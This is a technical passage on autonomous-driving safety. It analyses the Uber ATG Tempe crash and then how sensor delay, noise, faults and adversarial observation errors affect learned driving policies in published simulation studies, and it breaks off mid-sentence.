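Cruise's software gave too much weight to an old observation of the bus, while Uber's discarded old observations that were still useful. A tracker can avoid Uber's error by storing an object's measured motion separately from its label. Something that has just moved 4 m sideways is probably still moving sideways, whether it is a bicycle or a person. After the crash, ATG changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In ATG's simulation of the crash,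 the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. However, ATG ran this simulation already knowing what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

### The second in which the system held back its brakes

ATG defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. ATG introduced this pause, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the system braked if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to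 make the impact less severe.

Action suppression began 1.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg and ended 0.2 seconds before. The SUV lost less than 3 mph in that second, and only because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. Braking immediately within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If deceleration had been allowed to increase at 20 m/s³, the faster rate ATG allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough figures suggest that removing the pause would not have been enough without also relaxing the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase.

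Earlier recognition would have made a larger difference. When the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within its original limits. It could still have stopped in time until about 2.2 seconds before impact, but the correct prediction came roughly one second after that.

### The operator and the company

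ATG relied on the operator to handle whatever the system could not. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and she looked down towards it from about six seconds to one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

ATG had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, mainly because slowing the car gave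 her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

The event the system failed to predict, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, was ordinary. ATG trained its operators to expect it, and its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed video of its operators, although occasional checks over the previous year had found 18 who broke the phone policy.

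The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees that repeated uneventful trips inevitably reduce a supervisor's vigilance, but objects to ranking the operator's failure above the company's. The system's design supports his objection, because the system gave no alert when suppression began and sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Still, fading attention alone does not easily explain why the operator watched television for the whole trip.

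### What a half-second delay costs

A system that recognises every hazard correctly still needs time to respond. The observation delay is the time the sensor takes to capture the scene plus the time software takes to turn the measurements into a list of road users. The policy then takes time to choose an action, and the brakes or steering take time to carry it out. If sensing takes 0.1 seconds, processing 0.15, the decision 0.1 and actuation 0.15, the total delay is 0.5 seconds.

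A delay adds to a vehicle's stopping distance because the vehicle keeps moving before it responds. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write this added distance as $vL$ for a speed $v$ and a total delay $L$. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other, and the front car brakes. If the rear car starts braking 0.5 s later and both brake equally hard, their braking distances are the same, but the rear car travels an extra $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ m. It therefore needs a gap of at least 10 m, plus an allowance for measurement errors or weaker brakes. With a gap of 8 m and both cars braking at 6 m/s², it would hit the front car at a relative speed of 3 m/s.

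By the same calculation, the SUV in Tempe, travelling at 43 mph, covered about 19 m of its remaining 22 m during the one second of action suppression.

### Adding past actions to the state

A delay also breaks the Markov property. Suppose a policy acts on data that are three decision steps old. The car's present speed depends on the policy's actions during those steps, which the latest observation doesn't include. Two identical observations can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on whether the car has since braked or accelerated.

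If the delay is fixed and known, adding the missing actions to the state solves this problem. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the augmented state for a delay of $\Delta$ steps as the last observed state together with the $\Delta$ actions taken since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1})$$

The policy can then calculate a belief about the present state by moving the old state forward through the transition model, one action at a time:

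$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-\Delta+1},\ldots,s_{t-1}}\ \prod_{k=t-\Delta}^{t-1} T(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})$$

This is the prediction step of a POMDP belief update, repeated $\Delta$ times without a correction because no newer observation has arrived. Averaging the reward over this belief gives an MDP, so standard MDP methods apply. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) adds that a constant delay in carrying out actions is equivalent to a constant delay in observing the state, so the same method also applies to brakes that respond after a constant delay.

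Delay makes the problem harder by multiplying the number of states. With five actions and a delay of three steps, there are $5^3 = 125$ possible action sequences for every original state. Bouton and colleagues' intersection model had about 23 million states, four actions and ten decisions a second. A half-second delay, or five steps, would multiply its states by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, to about 24 billion. A neural network can take the past actions as a few extra inputs instead of listing every state, but it still has more situations to learn.

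*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the conversion as preserving optimality, meaning that the best policy for the augmented MDP is the best one available to a vehicle with that delay, though a vehicle without the delay could do better. The past actions determine fairly precisely where the ego vehicle is now, but they give little information about what other drivers have done since the last observation. If the car ahead started braking at 6 m/s² just after it, half a second later that car is 3 m/s slower than in the policy's data.

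### When the delay varies

A vehicle's delay is rarely constant, so the policy's input must also show which of its recent actions the latest observation already reflects. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) includes the current delays in the state, along with at least the last $K$ actions, where $K$ is the longest possible observation and action delay combined. With five possible actions and an observation delay of one to three steps, this multiplies the number of states by up to 375, compared with 125 if only the past actions are added. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) uses a related state that includes the number of steps since the last observation arrived.

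Both approaches can fail if the policy isn't given the age of its data. At 20 m/s, an observation that could be either 0.1 or 0.3 seconds old leaves the distance to a stationary object uncertain by 4 m. A time stamp removes that uncertainty, as it does for a late radio message. Without one, the delay is a hidden variable, and the problem becomes a POMDP in which the policy must estimate the delay as well as the traffic.

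An engineer can also make a variable delay constant by holding every observation until the longest possible delay has passed. This simplifies the problem, but the policy then always acts on data as old as the longest delay. The method also requires a known maximum delay, which *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) assumes. Its model draws each delay at random from a fixed distribution, but in a real vehicle, processing may take longest when the most road users are present, so the delay could be longest in the scenes where the vehicle can least tolerate it.

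None of these methods would have corrected the error in Tempe. The system had recent measurements of Herzberg's position throughout, and the prediction was late because the software kept discarding the earlier ones.

### Driving tests with added delay

Weng and Yun measured the effect of delay in closed-loop tests in CARLA. Their policy drives from a single camera image, the car's speed and a route command. Smaller images take less time to process but make traffic lights harder to recognise, so they compared policies with fixed image sizes and one that switched to full size within 5 m of a traffic light. Each version drove four routes at three traffic levels (none, light and heavier), for 12 runs.

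| Image size | Delay | Routes completed | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per run | Red lights run (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 50 ms | 12 | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Reduced | 100 ms | 12 | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Full | 100 ms | 11 | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Full | 150 ms | 11 | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |

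At 200 ms, the fixed-size and multi-size versions each finished at most one of 12 routes and had a collision on at least ten.

Late braking can't explain all of these collisions. Four of the 12 runs had no other vehicles or pedestrians, so at least two of the ten collisions must have happened on empty streets. The jump in lane crossings at 150 ms suggests that steering errors contributed. A policy that corrects its position using an old image may keep turning after the car is already straight, then overcorrect in the other direction. A 200 ms delay adds only 2 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s, but it can make the steering unstable.

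The exact threshold probably depends on the setup. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between decisions to match the delay, so at 200 ms the policy made five decisions a second instead of 20. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of old data and infrequent decisions. The policy didn't receive its past actions, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss an augmented state would recover. With 12 runs, the differences between one, two and three collisions could easily be chance, but the rise to seven at 150 ms and to ten or more at 200 ms is too large to dismiss.

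Delayed data can also postpone a warning by more than the delay itself. *LAVQA* (2025), a framework in which a person helps an automated vehicle make decisions, calculates the risk of collision from delayed data. In its right-turn scenario, the system recognised high risk 0.29 seconds later with a 100 ms delay and 0.75 seconds later with a 200 ms delay. With a delay of 300 ms or more, it did not recognise the high risk before the collision. These figures measure recognition in a few scenarios, so they don't give a collision rate.

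Newer driving systems often combine data of different ages. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a large video model in the background while a smaller planner chooses an action in about 110 ms. In the Bench2Drive tests, the planner receives current camera images, but the background model's analysis of the scene is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old. Blocking the current images reduced success in emergency-braking scenes from 88% to 62%. Some of that drop may have come from removing an input the planner had learned to expect, so it doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

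Bench2Drive normally pauses the simulated traffic while the policy chooses an action, so its standard scores leave out decision time. One system in Wang and colleagues' comparison takes 2.5 seconds per decision and scored 79.3, just behind SWIFT's 80.3. On a real road, a car using that system at 10 m/s would travel 25 m before the system made its first decision.

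## Highway, merging and parking policies tested with noise and faults

Weng and Yun tested a driving policy by delaying its data. Researchers test the effects of wrong or missing data in much the same way. They train a policy on exact data, corrupt its observations without retraining it, and count the collisions. The test has to be closed-loop because a policy that brakes in response to an error changes the car's distance from every other vehicle, and therefore its next observation.

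The results depend heavily on which kind of error the researchers add:

- Independent noise is a new random error at every time step.
- Persistent bias is the same error, or nearly the same, at every step.
- A dropped frame is a step with no new data.
- A faulty report is a large error in the data on one vehicle, while the rest of the list is correct.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose a sensor measures the position $x_t$ of a car ahead as

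$$\hat x_t = x_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the software averages $n$ readings, allowing for the car's movement between them, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Ten readings reduce 0.5 m of noise to about 0.16 m, but a constant bias of 0.5 m stays at 0.5 m however many readings the software averages.

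Real errors are often somewhere in between. If any two readings have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, ten readings reduce 0.5 m only to 0.37 m, and no number of readings can bring it below 0.35 m.

Noise in position measurements affects speed estimates more than a constant bias does. A tracker that estimates speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart, each with 0.5 m of independent noise, gets a speed error with a standard deviation of 7.1 m/s. A constant bias adds no speed error because it cancels out when the tracker subtracts one position from the other.

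Noise and bias also affect decisions differently. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s and brakes when the measured gap falls below 10 m. If the sensor always overstates the gap by 3 m, the car brakes 0.6 seconds late. With independent noise, it tends to brake early, because a single low reading can trigger braking. The same effect is dangerous when a car is waiting to pull out, because a single reading that overstates the gap can set it moving.

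With independent noise, the chance that ten readings in a row each overstate the distance by at least one standard deviation is about 1 in 100 million, so a test with such noise provides little evidence about sustained errors. Some collisions happen only when an error persists in one direction. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, a cut-in collision required noise with a leftward bias.

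### REINS on a simulated highway

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner whose driving rules, such as braking hard when the time to collision is below 2 seconds, come from a large language model. The language model writes most of the rules in advance because it is too slow to consult at every decision. On the road, the planner looks up the rules that fit the scene and scores five actions: speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. It then predicts the outcome of each of the highest-scoring actions over the next five steps, or one second, and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome.

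Cui and colleagues compared REINS with Plan-R1, a policy trained by trial and error on rewards that a language model helped design. They tested both on a simulated highway with 15 observable vehicles, in 20-second episodes of 100 decisions each. The other vehicles braked and changed lanes in response to the ego vehicle. The noise was Gaussian, scaled to a percentage of each variable's normal spread. If gaps between cars had a standard deviation of 20 m, 10% noise would be an error of about 2 m. The table shows the share of episodes with at least one collision.

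| Errors added | REINS | Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88% | 16.50% |

At 10% noise, the collision rate rose by about 2.5 percentage points for REINS and about 7 for Plan-R1. The relative increases were much closer, at 44% for REINS and 55% for Plan-R1. Most of REINS's lead under noise already existed with clean data. The smallest changes may be due to chance, since the rise from 5.67% to 5.92% is two or three episodes in a thousand and the published noise results don't include the spread between runs.

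Cui and colleagues attribute REINS's robustness to the safety margin in its rules, which is estimated from data, and to the planner's check, which simulates each action instead of relying on a single reading. This is plausible, particularly as the simulation uses several recent values of each variable, which should smooth out some of the noise. In a test without noise, replacing the learned prediction model with one in which every vehicle keeps a constant velocity raised the collision rate on the highway from 5.67% to 8.47%, which was slightly more harm than the strongest noise did. But the researchers didn't repeat this comparison with noise, so it is unclear how much the check contributes to robustness.

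The planner's inputs include quantities that a real vehicle would calculate from others, such as the time to collision. On a road, an error in the measured position of the car ahead would change both the gap and the time to collision. The test appears to add noise to each variable separately, so one input may be too high while a related one is too low. This gives a planner that uses several related inputs some protection that it wouldn't have on a road.

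The frame-drop test was also mild. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of being lost, about one episode in five contains two lost frames in a row, and about one in a hundred contains three, a gap of 0.6 seconds. A cable fault or an overloaded processor could cause a much longer gap. Cui and colleagues left out occlusion, map errors and tracking errors such as mistaking one vehicle for another. They also say that even without noise or faults, the collision rates in their deliberately difficult traffic are too high for deployment.

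### One false position at an on-ramp

A faulty report about one vehicle can also affect vehicles whose own data are correct. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, studied this in a simulation of four automated cars where a single-lane on-ramp joins a single-lane road. The cars learned to cooperate so that all four would get through the merge quickly without colliding. Each car received its own state and data on up to four neighbours, one ahead and one behind on each road. The data on each neighbour included a flag for whether it existed, its relative position and speed, and its lane.

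The researchers first trained the cars on correct data, then added random errors to one car's data about one neighbouring car. In one published example, car 1 receives a false position for car 4 at the ninth time step. The correct position would have given car 1 reason to brake, but it doesn't slow down, and the two cars collide two steps later.

An error in the other direction causes delays instead. In a second example, car 4's data place car 2 farther back than it is, and moving more slowly. Car 4 brakes to avoid a collision that would not have happened. Cars 1 and 3 then have to brake too, and the last car passes the merge well behind the leader. Their policies had adapted to a partner that behaves sensibly, and car 4's braking makes no sense given where car 2 is.

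### Training the cars to expect faults

One of the two changes Shi and colleagues made to the training was to add a second network, a fault injector, that learns to choose harmful errors. The program randomly picks which car gets the false data and which neighbour the data describe. The injector sets the errors in position and speed within a fixed limit. Its reward is the negative of the four cars' combined reward, so causing collisions or delays increases it.

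They also gave each car a recurrent network. For each neighbour, this network estimates the probability that the present data are faulty and the neighbour's true position and speed. The policy then chooses an acceleration

$$a_i = \mu(\hat o_i,\ \tilde p_i,\ \tilde o_i)$$

from the possibly faulty observation $\hat o_i$, the fault probabilities $\tilde p_i$ and the corrected estimates $\tilde o_i$. Because the policy still has the original data, it can ignore a bad correction. The recurrent network and the critics learn from the simulator's true state, which the cars would not need on the road.

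The table compares the complete method with a version that has no recurrent network and with MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together. All three were trained six times with the fault injector. The first column of results shows the average over the six runs, and the other columns come from each method's best run.

| Method | Collisions with the injector's faults, average | No faults, best run | Random faults, best run | Faults from an injector retrained against the policy, best run |
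|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MADDPG | 22.9% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| Fault-tolerant training, no recurrent network | 15.1% | 10.1% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Complete method | 12.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% |

The complete method had the fewest collisions in every column. Shi and colleagues describe its performance as close to what is possible without faults, since standard MADDPG averaged 11.3% when it trained and drove with correct data. I think that is too generous, because the complete method's best run had a collision rate of 2.4% without faults and 10.4% with random ones.

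It is less clear which part of the method matters most. In the first column, the new training procedure removes 7.8 percentage points and the recurrent network another 2.6. The procedure's main change seems to be that the critics receive correct data, which would support giving exact data only to the critic. With random faults, however, the procedure alone makes almost no difference, and the recurrent network accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

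It's also surprising that the injector sometimes causes fewer collisions than random faults, even though it is trained to lower the cars' reward. Standard cars trained with random faults collided in 21.2% of episodes when the faults were random and 18.4% when an injector chose them. But with the injector, they took longer to get through the merge and their reward fell much further. The injector had learned to make cars brake unnecessarily, which reduced the reward more than causing collisions would. An engineer who wants to find collisions has to reward the injector for collisions specifically.

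In 1,000 episodes, the recurrent network detected 9,296 of 9,708 faulty reports and raised only 37 false alarms in 59,748 correct ones. Its corrections were less accurate, reducing the average position error from 9.10 m to 3.36 m, which is still most of a car's length. The original errors were fairly easy to notice because they were large. A neighbouring vehicle can't suddenly move 6 m forward, and in one example the network flagged such a jump immediately.

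A slow drift took longer to recognise. In another example, the error in a neighbour's position grew by 1 m at each time step and the error in its speed by 0.4 m/s. The network flagged the fault only at the fourth step, when the position was wrong by 4 m, because until then the data looked like a car accelerating normally. A constant bias present from the first frame would be even harder to detect, since the reported car would move like a real one but in the wrong place.

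### Parking among other moving cars

In a parking lot, even small errors matter because cars pass close to one another. In *CoPark*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a parking policy by self-play on exact data. Before a car starts its final manoeuvre, a conventional planner works out a path into the space from the map alone. The policy then adjusts this plan when other vehicles are near. It can change the car's speed a lot, even stopping or backing up to let someone pass, but it keeps the steering close to the plan.

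The researchers tested the trained policy in recorded parking-lot scenes where the other cars slow down for the ego vehicle. They added Gaussian noise to the position and heading of every other moving vehicle.

| Noise in position and heading | Parked successfully | Hit another moving vehicle | Hit a parked car, wall or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.10 m, 2° | 83.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
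| 0.25 m, 5° | 81.2% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 m, 10° | 75.6% | 5.6% | 2.2% |

Collisions with other moving vehicles more than doubled at the highest noise level, while collisions with fixed objects hardly changed. Wei and colleagues explain that fixed-object collisions stayed steady because the steering follows a plan based on the map. This is an advantage of the design, but they didn't add any errors to the map, so the test was almost certain to produce this result. If the map placed a wall 0.5 m from its true position, the plan would be wrong.

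The success rate fell by 9.1 percentage points, but collisions account for only 3.7 of them. In the remaining cases, the car probably ran out of time. One possible reason is the way the policy measures the threat from its neighbours:

$$\text{threat} = \sum_j \max(0,\,-\dot d_j)\; e^{-d_j/d_0}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, $-\dot d_j$ is the speed at which it approaches, and $d_0$ sets how quickly the threat fades with distance. Suppose the software calculates the closing speed from successive positions, ten times a second. With 0.5 m of new noise each time, a stationary neighbour would seem to approach and retreat at random. The formula counts only the approaches, so the neighbour would appear to approach at 2.8 m/s on average, a typical speed in a parking lot. The car would keep giving way to vehicles that aren't moving. Wei and colleagues don't say how they calculate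 the closing speed, so this is only a guess.

A real car would smooth the positions with a tracker, which would remove much of this noise, so the test may exaggerate the harm from independent errors. It also doesn't include the persistent errors that a tracker would leave in.

### Adding a forecast of danger

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tried a different remedy by training an extra network to predict how many time steps remain before the car next crashes or leaves the road. They gave this prediction to the policy along with its usual input, which includes 120 simulated lidar distances of up to 50 m.

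The researchers added Gaussian noise to the lidar distances and ran 500 recorded Waymo scenes at each noise level. With CPO, a standard method for learning under safety limits, the average penalty per scene rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With the forecast added, it stayed below 3. The penalty is not a collision rate, because the simulator adds 2 points for each time step with a crash and another 2 for each step off the road. One car that spends five steps off the road could therefore score the same as five separate crashes.

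Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the forecast steadies the policy's output, since it can't add new information about the traffic when the network calculates it from the same noisy distances. They compared 100 observations with and without noise, and found that the forecast made little difference to the variation in the policy's actions at 1% noise but greatly reduced that variation at 10%. If the lidar range is scaled evenly, those levels correspond to errors of 0.5 m and 5 m.

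On clean Waymo data, adding the forecast to CPO reduced the average cost from 2.00 to 1.52, but the car reached its destination in 82% of scenes, down from 88%. Some of the added robustness may therefore come from more hesitant driving. The researchers tested only Gaussian noise and say that more realistic sensor errors still need testing.

### Can these remedies help with a vehicle that is never reported?

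None of these four tests removes one vehicle from the input while leaving the rest of the data intact. Shi and colleagues came closest, because their input includes a flag for whether each neighbour exists. They left the flag unchanged because they considered it difficult or impossible to corrupt. But a missed detection does corrupt it, and they could have simulated one by setting the flag and the rest of that neighbour's data to zero.

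Checking actions by simulation doesn't help when a vehicle is missing from the input. If a slow car ahead is left out, the simulation starts with an empty lane and predicts that speeding up is safe. The check protects against bad decisions based on accurate data, and to some extent against noise if it uses several readings, but it can make an unsafe action appear safe when the starting state is wrong.

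An observation history helps if the vehicle was in the data earlier. A tracker can keep a car in the list for a second or two after the detector loses it, and a fault detector could flag a car that disappears in the middle of a lane, just as Shi and colleagues' network flags a 6 m jump. Neither method helps with a car that was missing from the first frame onwards, because there are no earlier observations to compare with.

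Even then, adding errors in training can help a little, provided they include missing vehicles. In the doctoral thesis *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Turlej (2023) built simple sensor models that simulate limited range, occlusion, missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and errors in the estimated state, and used them to train driving policies by reinforcement learning.

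A policy trained this way still can't locate an unreported car, but it can learn that an empty space in the data is sometimes occupied. If 1% of apparently clear lane changes lead into an unreported car, and a crash carries a penalty of 100 points, each such lane change has an expected penalty of 1 point. The policy therefore learns to skip lane changes that gain it less than 1 point. It may also learn from indirect signs, such as a van that brakes for no visible reason. It would learn neither from training with small amounts of Gaussian noise, because every vehicle would still be in the list.

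To find the car itself, the vehicle needs another source of information, such as a second sensor that fails for different reasons or a report from another vehicle.

### Scores that can't be compared

At their highest noise levels, REINS had a collision rate of 8.14% and CoPark 7.8%, counting both kinds of collision. These rates are not comparable because the two tests measure different things.

| Test | Error | What the score counts |
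|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Up to 10% of each variable's normal spread | 20-second highway episodes with any collision |
| Shi and colleagues | An average of 9.1 m in one neighbour's position | Merges by four cooperating cars with a collision |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 0.5 m and 10° for every moving neighbour | Parking attempts of up to three minutes that end in a collision |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | Random errors in lidar distances | Points for crashing or leaving the road |

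If a parking attempt lasts one minute on average, REINS had roughly three times as many collisions per minute as CoPark. But these adjusted rates aren't a fair comparison either, because a highway collision at 25 m/s is much more serious than a scrape in a parking lot. Comparing how much each rate rose doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how 10% noise on a highway compares with 0.5 m of noise in a parking lot.

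Collision rates also depend on whether other cars can react to the tested vehicle. In a test on recorded German highway traffic, REINS's collision rate rose from 6.12% when nearby cars repeated their recorded movements to 6.94% when they could react to it. CoPark's rate, however, fell from 6.0% to 4.1% when the other cars could react.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. REINS and Plan-R1 drove in the same simulated traffic with the same levels of noise, so it is reasonable to conclude that REINS was safer there. To compare REINS with the fault-tolerant merging cars, researchers would have to run both in the same scenes and specify the errors in metres and seconds.

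## Policies facing the worst error within a limit

Tests with random noise almost never produce certain dangerous errors, such as ten readings in a row that all overstate a gap. A designer can instead set a limit on the size of the error and prepare the policy for the worst error within that limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this approach as the state-adversarial MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

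### An adversary between the sensors and the policy

At each step the traffic has a true state $s$. An adversary picks a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, and the policy chooses its action based on $\hat s$. The traffic then develops from $s$, because the adversary changes only what the policy observes. $B(s)$ might contain every version of the scene in which each car is within 0.5 m of its true position.

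The value of a policy $\pi$ against the strongest adversary is

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\right]$$

The policy acts on $\hat s$, while the transition model and the reward use $s$. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a policy has finished training, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the policy's exact worst-case value.

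A POMDP assigns each possible reading a probability, which the designer fixes before looking for a policy. In a state-adversarial MDP, the error instead depends on the policy. If the error limit is 0.5 m and a policy pulls out whenever the measured gap exceeds 30 m, the adversary can report 30.1 m when the true gap is 29.7 m. A policy with a 35 m threshold would face different errors, so no single observation model fits both. The adversary can also overstate the gap by the full 0.5 m every time, so a state-adversarial MDP covers a constant bias within the limit.

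An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state-adversarial MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, even among those that choose actions partly at random. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy earns no reward once the adversary swaps the states, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

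Suppose a lane is either clear or blocked, and the adversary can report either as the other. A policy that always goes does best when the lane is clear, and one that always waits does best when it is blocked. The adversary will give a false report to any policy that responds to reports. The designer has to trade one case off against the other, which again requires some estimate of the probability that the lane is blocked.

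### The bound on lost value and the training penalty

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much value a policy can lose to the adversary:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a policy brakes 90% of the time on the true reading and 60% of the time on a false one, and otherwise holds its speed, the distance is 0.3. The constant $\alpha$ is $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest possible reward. A policy whose action probabilities hardly change anywhere within the permitted sets can't lose much reward.

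The bound is too loose to guarantee safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but no two values can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 1% in every state.

Its practical use is to suggest what to penalise in training. The total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits it from above. For a policy that draws its acceleration from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$, the penalty becomes

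$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^2$$

For each state visited in training, the program searches the permitted set for the false reading that most changes the average acceleration, then penalises the square of that change. The bound depends on the largest change over all states, but the penalty adds up changes over visited states only, so a policy may still react erratically in situations that did not arise in training.

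They tested the penalty on simulated walking robots and video games, not on driving. The table shows average rewards for two of the robots, trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method.

| Training | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, random errors | Hopper, strongest attack | Humanoid, no errors | Humanoid, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
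| Attacked during half of training | 174 | 141 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| With the penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Random errors within the limit reduced the ordinary hopper's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 77%. A test with random noise can therefore make a fragile policy look reliable. Training the robot under attack, without the penalty, left it barely able to perform even with perfect readings.

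Starting with small errors can make such training gentler. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* raises the noise gradually as the cars learn, and reports a success rate of over 70% for merging onto a multi-lane highway.

### Lane changes with steadier decisions

In *Towards safe autonomous driving*, He and Lv (2024) trained a driving policy and an attacker together on lane changes on a busy simulated highway. The attacker learned to alter the observations so that the policy's action probabilities changed as much as possible, and the policy learned to maximise its reward while keeping that change below a set bound. He and Lv report that the policy drove well and withstood the attacks.

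*Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, gives collision counts for a similar method. The attacker could multiply readings by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and shift them by up to 0.05, so a car 30 m ahead could appear to be anywhere from about 24 to 36 m away. The policy chose between staying in lane, moving left and moving right.

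In normal traffic under attack, the action probabilities of the robust policy changed about a hundredth as much as those of a policy trained with PPO. Yet the robust policy averaged more collisions, 0.55 compared with 0.30 for the PPO policy. In dense traffic it averaged fewer, 1.40 compared with 1.80. The spreads are wide enough that neither difference means much, but if steadier action probabilities were closely linked to safety, a hundredfold improvement in steadiness should have reduced collisions more clearly.

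The reward may partly explain this. A collision deducted only 0.1 points, while driving at 26 m/s earned about 0.74 points per step. However, a collision may also have ended the run and kept the vehicle from earning later rewards. A penalty on changed actions makes a policy more consistent, so a policy that takes too many risks will take them more consistently.

### An attacker rewarded only for collisions

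*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025) gives the attacker a point for causing a collision and nothing otherwise. An attacker rewarded for reducing the driver's reward may only make the car slow or uncomfortable, much as the fault injector in the on-ramp study learned to cause needless braking. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that training was more useful when the adversary was only partly opposed to the driver, though their adversary disturbed the driving environment and not the observations.

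The attacker also plans ahead. At each step it picks a target acceleration for the car, and a search finds the small change in the readings that brings the policy's output closest to that target. A series of slightly wrong accelerations can put the car in a position where a collision is hard to avoid.

The driving policy trains against this attacker under two constraints. The first keeps the policy's acceleration under false readings close to what it would be under correct ones, which serves the same purpose as Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The second uses the attacker's estimate of collision risk to rule out dangerous actions when the readings are correct. Without this second constraint, a policy trained on false readings might learn to give too little weight to correct ones.

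The only driving task is an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO, with a top speed of 15 m/s. The policy controls acceleration alone. The study compares the new method, IGCARL, with six others:

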